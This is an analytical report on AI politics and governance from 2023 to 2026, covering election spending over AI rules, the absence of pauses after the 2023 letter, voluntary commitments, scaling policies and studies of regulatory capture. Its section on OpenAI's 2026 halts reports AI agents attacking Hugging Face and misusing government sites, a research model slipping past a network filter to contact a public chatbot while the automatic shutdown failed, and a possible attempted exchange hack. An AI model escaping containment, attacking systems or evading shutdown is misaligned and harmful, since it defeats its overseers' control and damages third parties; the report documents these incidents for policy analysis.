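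By 6 November 2026, funds supporting stricter rules had spent $44.4 million on federal races and the industry's funds had spent $27.9 million, according to the election filings that Gage cites. Much of the money for stricter rules came from a frontier developer. These totals exclude state elections, the main focus of Meta's funds.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 and became Leading the Future's main target. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him before the Democratic primary in June, while groups supporting him spent $19.26 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39.1 per cent of the vote to his 35 per cent.

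Bores lost, as the side that spent less had wanted, but the result was hardly a vote against regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue much the same rules. He told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". People had expected Lasher to win anyway, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The attacks on Bores may have cost him votes, made him famous enough to come close, or done both. Earlier in the campaign, each side had produced a poll that seemed to show its own advertisements working (Transformer, *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*).

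### November 2026

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage identifies. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

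The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. These results suggest that party mattered more than AI money in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. All five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, but four of them were Republicans. The fifth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing to his party cannot explain his defeat.

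Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because funds choose which races to enter. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of 93 contests in 2026, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's early successes are weak evidence for the same reason. In March its Republican arm spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texans who won their primaries outright with Trump's endorsement. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out that neither race had been close. Axios wrote that these victories and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina had all but guaranteed three new friendly legislators, but Buckhout lost in November.

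It is also unclear how many people's votes depended on AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since voters may care about data centres without changing which party they choose.

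The funds may have been trying to influence sitting politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that they were partly "sending a signal" about what happens to a legislator who leads on AI regulation. Election results cannot measure that effect, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce. Nathan Calvin of Encode said after the Bores race that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and said it would be back in 2028.

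## What companies did after their promises

No frontier developer announced a pause in the six months after the open letter of March 2023. Google spent those months training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4 and the kind of model the letter had asked laboratories not to train. Google said on 10 May that Gemini was already in training. When it presented the model in December, it reported that the largest version had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 standard tests.

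No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 between late March and late September 2023, but gaps of that length were normal. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3 after almost three years, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. A large model takes months to train and more months to test, so half a year without a stronger model from OpenAI is not evidence that it held back in response to the letter. OpenAI also kept adding to its existing products. On 23 March 2023, the day after the letter's date, it announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services.

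A deliberate slowdown should be distinguishable from an ordinary delay because the company would say what it had stopped and why, leave idle some computers it could have used, and name a condition for starting again. Few delays before 2026 came close to meeting this description. Meta postponed the largest of its Llama 4 models in 2025, reportedly because its engineers could not improve it enough. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model that July, and Altman cited extra safety tests, but the delay affected the release and not training, and lasted less than a month.

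### Musk's new company

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter he signed. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The pause would have barely slowed xAI, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had no model yet. xAI could have spent the six months catching up while OpenAI waited. This does not prove that Elon Musk signed the letter to give xAI that advantage. He had warned about AI for years and had helped found OpenAI partly because of that worry. But xAI never undertook anything like a pause itself, even after it had caught up.

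### Bigger models and bigger budgets

The largest training runs kept growing through 2025. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, except for Llama, where Meta published its own.

| Model | Release | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Announced December 2023 | About 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
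| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | About 4 × 10^26 |

The compute used in the largest training run grew about twentyfold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or nearly fivefold a year. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's from $28 billion to $72 billion. Those sums include buildings and equipment unrelated to frontier models, but both companies said AI was the main reason for the increase.

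One measure does seem to show a lull. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' scores for predicting text, where a lower number is better. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts GPT-3.5 at 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91, and reports a total fall of less than 0.10 by the end of 2025. The score therefore improved by less than 0.02 in almost three years after GPT-4. It then fell to 0.76 within a year. (The article calls the measure perplexity, which as usually defined cannot go below 1, so the numbers are presumably a related quantity.)

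During the lull, OpenAI put much of its effort into the extra training that produced the first reasoning models, released in September 2024. These models were far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, so the lull was not the kind of slowdown the letter called for. A text-prediction score largely fails to measure this advance.

### The promises companies made instead

Instead of pausing, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023 about how they would develop AI. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-made sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple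 joined in July 2024.

None of the promises limited how fast a company could train a stronger model. The July text applied only to systems more powerful than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not cover the models then on sale. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not end them.

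Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, if it could not keep the risks below that level, it promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". This conditional commitment to pause was the closest the industry came in these years to accepting the letter's main demand. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, though xAI's was still a draft.

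### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside testers attack its models or runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

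| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7 per cent, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50.)

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. This is a concern for frontier models because a thief who copies the weights also escapes every safeguard the developer applies to its own service. The second-weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they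 shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues could see only what companies published, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did, and it may have had good reason to keep security measures private. The total also favours companies that publish a lot, because public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and the security of model weights for three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. They wanted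 future commitments to be more precise, to suit each company's line of business, and to require companies to report progress.

None of the indicators behind the scores measures how quickly a company develops stronger models, so OpenAI could come first while building them as fast as it could.

### From a test to a halt

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework with a commitment to pause AI development under certain conditions. By May 2025, Anthropic had revised the policy several times but kept its basic logic.

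Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, meaning that the advance was worth at least a fourfold increase in computation, after allowing for better algorithms. If so, Anthropic had to test it for dangerous abilities. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the tests could not show that the model was well below that threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

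Crossing the threshold triggered two stricter standards, one against misuse by customers and one against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not meet them at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it had to restrict or withdraw the model, and pause training any model of similar or greater ability until its security was good enough.

Anthropic went through most of this sequence in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter standards and released the model the same day. It did not have to halt because the protections were ready. However, eight days earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A company in this position can avoid a halt by improving its protections or by lowering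 its requirements, and under a voluntary policy the same managers decide which. By the end of 2025, no frontier developer had publicly reported stopping a training run because a model had reached a threshold in its framework.

### Exits from the promise

Companies also wrote clauses about rivals into their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. In that case it would also press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

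OpenAI added its version in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

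The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model will already help anyone build a weapon, a second company protects very few people by withholding the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of training a model that escapes and does great damage. The risk is 5 per cent if one company goes ahead and 9.75 per cent if both do, so the second company nearly doubles it.

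In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train models without safeguards guaranteed in advance. It called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions, and denied giving in to the market. According to Nolan, the replacement policy commits the company to being open about risks and matching its rivals' safety efforts. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

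Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. The competition of 2026 was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and was the reason anyone wanted one. Some had predicted that investors and cloud companies, who pay for the training runs, would make any developer drop such a policy once it interfered with development, and that until then legislators would see the policy as a reason not to act. The first prediction has proved correct. The second is doubtful, because California's legislators wrote the idea of a published framework into law.

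That law does not restore the promise to stop. OpenAI, for example, now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* written around legal requirements and an older Preparedness Framework covering practices that may go beyond them. A stricter promise that appears only in the older document remains voluntary.

### OpenAI stops its strongest models

OpenAI made the first substantial halts in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI had also begun monitoring far more of its research, which took roughly 20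 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model was being trained to answer questions using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The model found a gap in the filter on the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

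OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others. The halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The halt beyond the affected run may have been shorter than those eleven days, because IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped that run first and decided on the rest later. OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September. It did not restart the run in which the model had escaped, and planned a new one with more alignment training.

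The halt was deliberate, since OpenAI said what it had stopped, why, and on what condition it would resume. It did not need a law, an agreement with rivals or an exemption from competition rules. The halt shows that a company with a huge business to protect can tell its staff to stop and have them obey. It does not resolve Sundar Pichai's doubt, expressed in 2023, that telling his engineers to stop would achieve much if others carried on.

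OpenAI's eleven-day halt was easier than the six-month pause the letter had asked for, partly because it was only about 6 per cent as long. If the world's stock of chips grows fourfold a year, eleven days add only about 4 per cent to it, so little extra computing power could build up during the halt. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public services kept running, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes, so customers went on paying. OpenAI also had a specific fault to repair. A company can tell when it has closed a gap in a filter, but it has no comparable way to tell when it understands its models well enough to build stronger ones.

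OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop that no company had in 2023. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had misused government websites. Continuing after another escape might have hurt the company more than losing eleven days of research. The halt is therefore better evidence that a company can stop after an accident than that it will stop before one happens.

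Outsiders also could not check much about the pause. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided when that condition had been met. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about this, so it was unclear whether the company had disclosed the whole problem it was pausing to fix.

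OpenAI later wrote that the halt had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to the same standards. The disadvantage does not seem to have lasted, since by the end of November the company had a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a stronger one that it had not released. A six-month halt could have set the company back much further, but there is no good way to estimate how much from these events.

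Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again. On 28 September, with the halt still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output would also stop if the control system broke down. That fixed the fault that had let the September run continue for hours. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

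On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a step that the company's own argument in February had seemed to rule out. The delay of at least six weeks was chiefly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei described it as a precaution and not a response to any particular incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. No rival had agreed to stop at the same time. Such a delay would be harder for a company that was behind, and Anthropic's leaders may have felt able to wait because they thought they were ahead, which is the case its revised policy provides for.

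## Research on how far industry shaped policy

Companies lobbied against strict AI rules between 2023 and 2025, and most of those rules failed or became milder. Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could other factors. Researchers have looked for better evidence by interviewing experts, coding news reports and analysing organisations' comments to federal agencies.

### What would prove capture

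*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition excludes bad laws that legislators write without pressure from companies, and good laws that companies persuade them to write. It covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks used the term in an older sense, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, to describe established firms seeking strict rules to keep out newcomers.

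It is hard to show that an outcome goes against the public interest, because people disagree about what that interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals, including harm prevention, innovation and competitiveness. Someone who puts innovation first may agree with Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047, and would then not call it regulatory capture, however much lobbying came before it.

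To show that industry caused a policy outcome, a researcher needs some idea of what officials would have done without the lobbying. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Stronger evidence would include a company's dated request, the officials' position before and after it, and a comparison with a similar government that faced the same choice with less lobbying.

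The amendments to SB 1047 come closer to meeting this standard than most cases. Anthropic requested changes in a July 2024 letter, and legislators adopted several of them the next month. Brookings (2024) also reported that possible misrepresentations of the bill's text had influenced its final amendment, so opponents may have changed the bill partly by describing it wrongly. But this was capture only if the amended bill was worse for the public. Dropping the perjury clause probably did little harm, but allowing penalties only after harm or an imminent threat is easier to object to.

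Some writers use the risk of capture as an argument against having a regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because they have more money than the general public and more at stake in each rule. Ball makes a similar case against a central AI regulator and notes that capture can happen without corruption. These arguments concern established agencies. The United States had hardly any frontier AI regulator to capture from 2023 to 2025, so the more relevant question was whether companies had kept the rules weak or prevented them.

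### Asking the experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

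| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
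| Status | Officials' deference to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

A former congressional staffer said that companies set the agenda by steering debate toward technical details, which they prefer to argue about because they know far more about them than officials do. Officials who accept those terms, the staffer said, are at a serious disadvantage from the start. Another expert thought that companies published their own safety policies partly to set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such policies, which fits that view, although legislators may simply have thought the policies were a good idea.

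Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps small firms out. Andreessen feared in 2023 that companies would use regulation to block competitors. The interviews suggest that specialists outside the industry mostly did not share his concern, though they do not refute it.

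Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and donations and gifts in only four, but these counts measure what experts noticed and believed, so they do not show that agenda-setting changed more laws. An expert can see that a company holds many dinners for legislators without knowing whether any legislator changed a vote afterwards. The interviews also took place about 18 months before Andreessen Horowitz and others launched their election fund, Leading the Future, so experts might well rank donations higher now. Ten of the interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, many of which compete with companies for officials' attention. These people see lobbying up close and perhaps have a reason to think it powerful.

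### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also recorded the justifications that appeared in the articles, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation.

The 100 articles came from two very different collections.

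| | Experts' collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| How the researchers chose them | At random from 100 articles that experts had gathered | From a search for AI policy news around three summits and the final talks on the EU AI Act |
| Instances of capture | 79 | 170 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials moving to industry jobs, or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
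| Articles with "regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The experts chose the articles in the first collection because they dealt with both regulation and capture, so many were bound to mention lobbying. The second collection is closer to ordinary news coverage. A news agency reports summits, lawsuits and new laws on the day they happen, but usually learns of a lobbyist's private meeting only after a leak or an investigation. The 40 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects what interested the experts, and the 3 per cent figure mostly reflects what Reuters covers. Neither figure measures how often companies lobbied. The ranking of the justifications is also uncertain, because "regulation stifles innovation" appeared in only one more article than red tape (16 against 15), and red tape was the more common of the two in the experts'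 collection.

Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label on which they could not agree. For example, one coder had treated a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government, and the two agreed to remove that label. Such discussion catches mistakes, but the first round shows that the coding depended a lot on the reader, so another team using the same list might have reached a rather different total.

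Many of the 249 instances would not meet the definition that Wei and colleagues use. Among the most common are breaches and strained readings of existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour, but a company does not shape a copyright law by breaking it. Birhane and colleagues also count a government's adoption of industry framing as a mechanism of capture. Their method therefore cannot separate capture from honest agreement, such as that of a minister who sincerely believes that AI will make the country richer.

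Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on any regulation. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger claim than their counts can support. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics. It also offers slight evidence of change over time. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit of early 2025, when JD Vance and other leaders began attacking regulation openly. The increase may also reflect a change in what Reuters chose to report.

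### The evidence in public comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested for "information capture", the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for industry gaining an advantage by submitting great volumes of technical material. If this happened with AI, businesses' comments to federal agencies should contain more technical evidence than other commenters'.

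The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, which are agencies' files on proposed rules or requests for information. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, mostly letters from individuals, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association between six and seven, a university or civil society group more than nine, and an individual two or three. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

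These results weaken the claim that industry can swamp regulators with evidence through comments alone. They also show that businesses cited little evidence even as companies called for evidence-based policy. Casper and colleagues had argued that industries use such calls to delay regulation, and Tran and colleagues suspect these businesses of doing the same.

The comparison does not account for some of industry's advantages. A company could overwhelm an agency with very long comments, and comparing comments of equal length would not detect this. Businesses were also the largest group, with 709 comments, and trade associations argue for them as well. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so firms may leave legal arguments to their associations. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes its own unpublished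 safety tests may cite nothing and still give the agency information that no university could.

Organisations of every type commonly cited their own work. More than half of the commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them made about 55 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets had not led to one. They review older research on other subjects, in which early studies found little sign that business comments had special influence, but later ones with more data found that businesses affected final rules disproportionately. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a well-funded group's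 comment to reject it in a way that will stand up in court. The analysis by Tran and colleagues records what people told officials, not what officials did as a result. The same is true of Leach's study of Senate hearings, the Harvard study of submissions on the AI Action Plan, and Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith's study of the EU consultation.

### What the public said it wanted

Opinion polls offer another test. What most people want is not always in the public interest, but there should be a reason when policy departs from public opinion for years. YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults about the pause on 3 April, shortly after the open letter appeared, and 41 per cent strongly supported a pause while another 28 per cent somewhat did. Critics thought the wording had led people towards supporting it. A few days later YouGov tried three wordings, each on a random third of a new sample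 of 1,000 citizens. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question.

| Poll in April 2023 | What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same text | 61% | 19% |
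| YouGov, second poll | No arguments from either side | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same text, plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |

YouGov asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which is vaguer and milder than what the letter proposed. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version of the question. About 330 people answered each wording in the second poll, so the small differences between those three results could be due to chance. Support for the wording used in both polls fell eight points in a few days, perhaps because the second poll had first asked about nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20 per cent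 chose.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a national survey from later in 2023 in which 71 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". But only 49 per cent of the same sample said that AI was developing too fast, while 30 per cent thought the pace was fine. Many people thus seem to have supported slowing AI development without thinking it was too fast. People tend to agree with survey statements, so the 49 per cent is probably the better guide to how many wanted a slower pace.

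Wording had a much larger effect on polls about SB 1047. For its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran a July poll whose question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as critics' worries about small developers. It found 59 per cent in support of the bill and 20 per cent opposed. In August the Chamber of Commerce's pollsters told voters that burdensome regulations like this one might drive investment and jobs out of California, and found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased". The fairest test was probably a poll that the institute worded with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters in that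 poll supported the bill.

The proposed ban on state AI laws was also unpopular. In a poll published by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's safety, 59 per cent of voters opposed the ban, and Republicans opposed it by 50 per cent to 31 (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks to rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Few people will say they oppose being careful, so this is weak evidence of support for any particular law, and the same poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI. By May 2026, nearly two thirds of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

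The public was not hostile to the technology itself. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes 82 weekly surveys from 2020 to 2022, in which average support for developing AI never fell below the middle of the scale. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 31 per cent the reverse.

Most people also did not care much about AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about it in daily life. Three years later Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put it among their two most important issues. Another poll ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though Gizmodo noted that it had risen more than any other over the past year. A legislator who ignored the majority in 2024 therefore risked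 few votes. This makes the polls weaker evidence of capture, because officials may neglect a popular but minor demand without any lobbying. Low public concern also made lobbying easier, since companies cared intensely about details that hardly any voters followed.

### Other explanations for weak rules

Legislative gridlock largely explains why Congress passed no strict AI rules, since even bipartisan proposals never reached a vote. But it cannot explain the outcome in California, where both houses passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. Gridlock also hurt the companies, because it kept Congress from overriding state laws.

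Fear of China is a better explanation for federal policy than for California's. Newsom's stated reasons for his veto concerned small models, risky uses and a lack of evidence, not China. The fear is also hard to separate from lobbying. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly urged policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. But officials responsible for defence had their own reasons to worry about a rival with stronger AI. The Fox poll suggests that voters were not pushing officials to hurry.

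Some of the policy that critics attribute to industry influence may instead reflect sincere agreement between officials and companies. Even Casper and colleagues describe the people who call for more evidence as a diverse group and caution against jumping to conclusions about them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to this group, had criticised AI companies for years. Timing can sometimes distinguish agreement from influence. The European Commission had left general-purpose models out of its draft AI Act before Google and OpenAI sent it their papers, so it seems to have already agreed with them on that point. France's change of position after Mistral began lobbying looks much more like influence.

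Industry money can influence policy even when experts sincerely agree with the companies. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies often support academics who already share their views instead of paying anyone to change them. This support changes nobody's opinion, but it means officials hear those academics' views more often. Researchers who looked only for officials or experts who had changed their minds would miss this kind of influence.

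Companies also lost several important fights. The EU placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and SB 53 became law over the objections of several trade associations. These defeats show that the industry could not always get what it wanted, but they are weaker evidence about its influence on the contents of laws. SB 53 passed only after its author had left out the liability provisions and the ban on dangerous releases that companies had fought the year before. The industry was also divided in the two American fights. Anthropic, a frontier developer, opposed the ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53.
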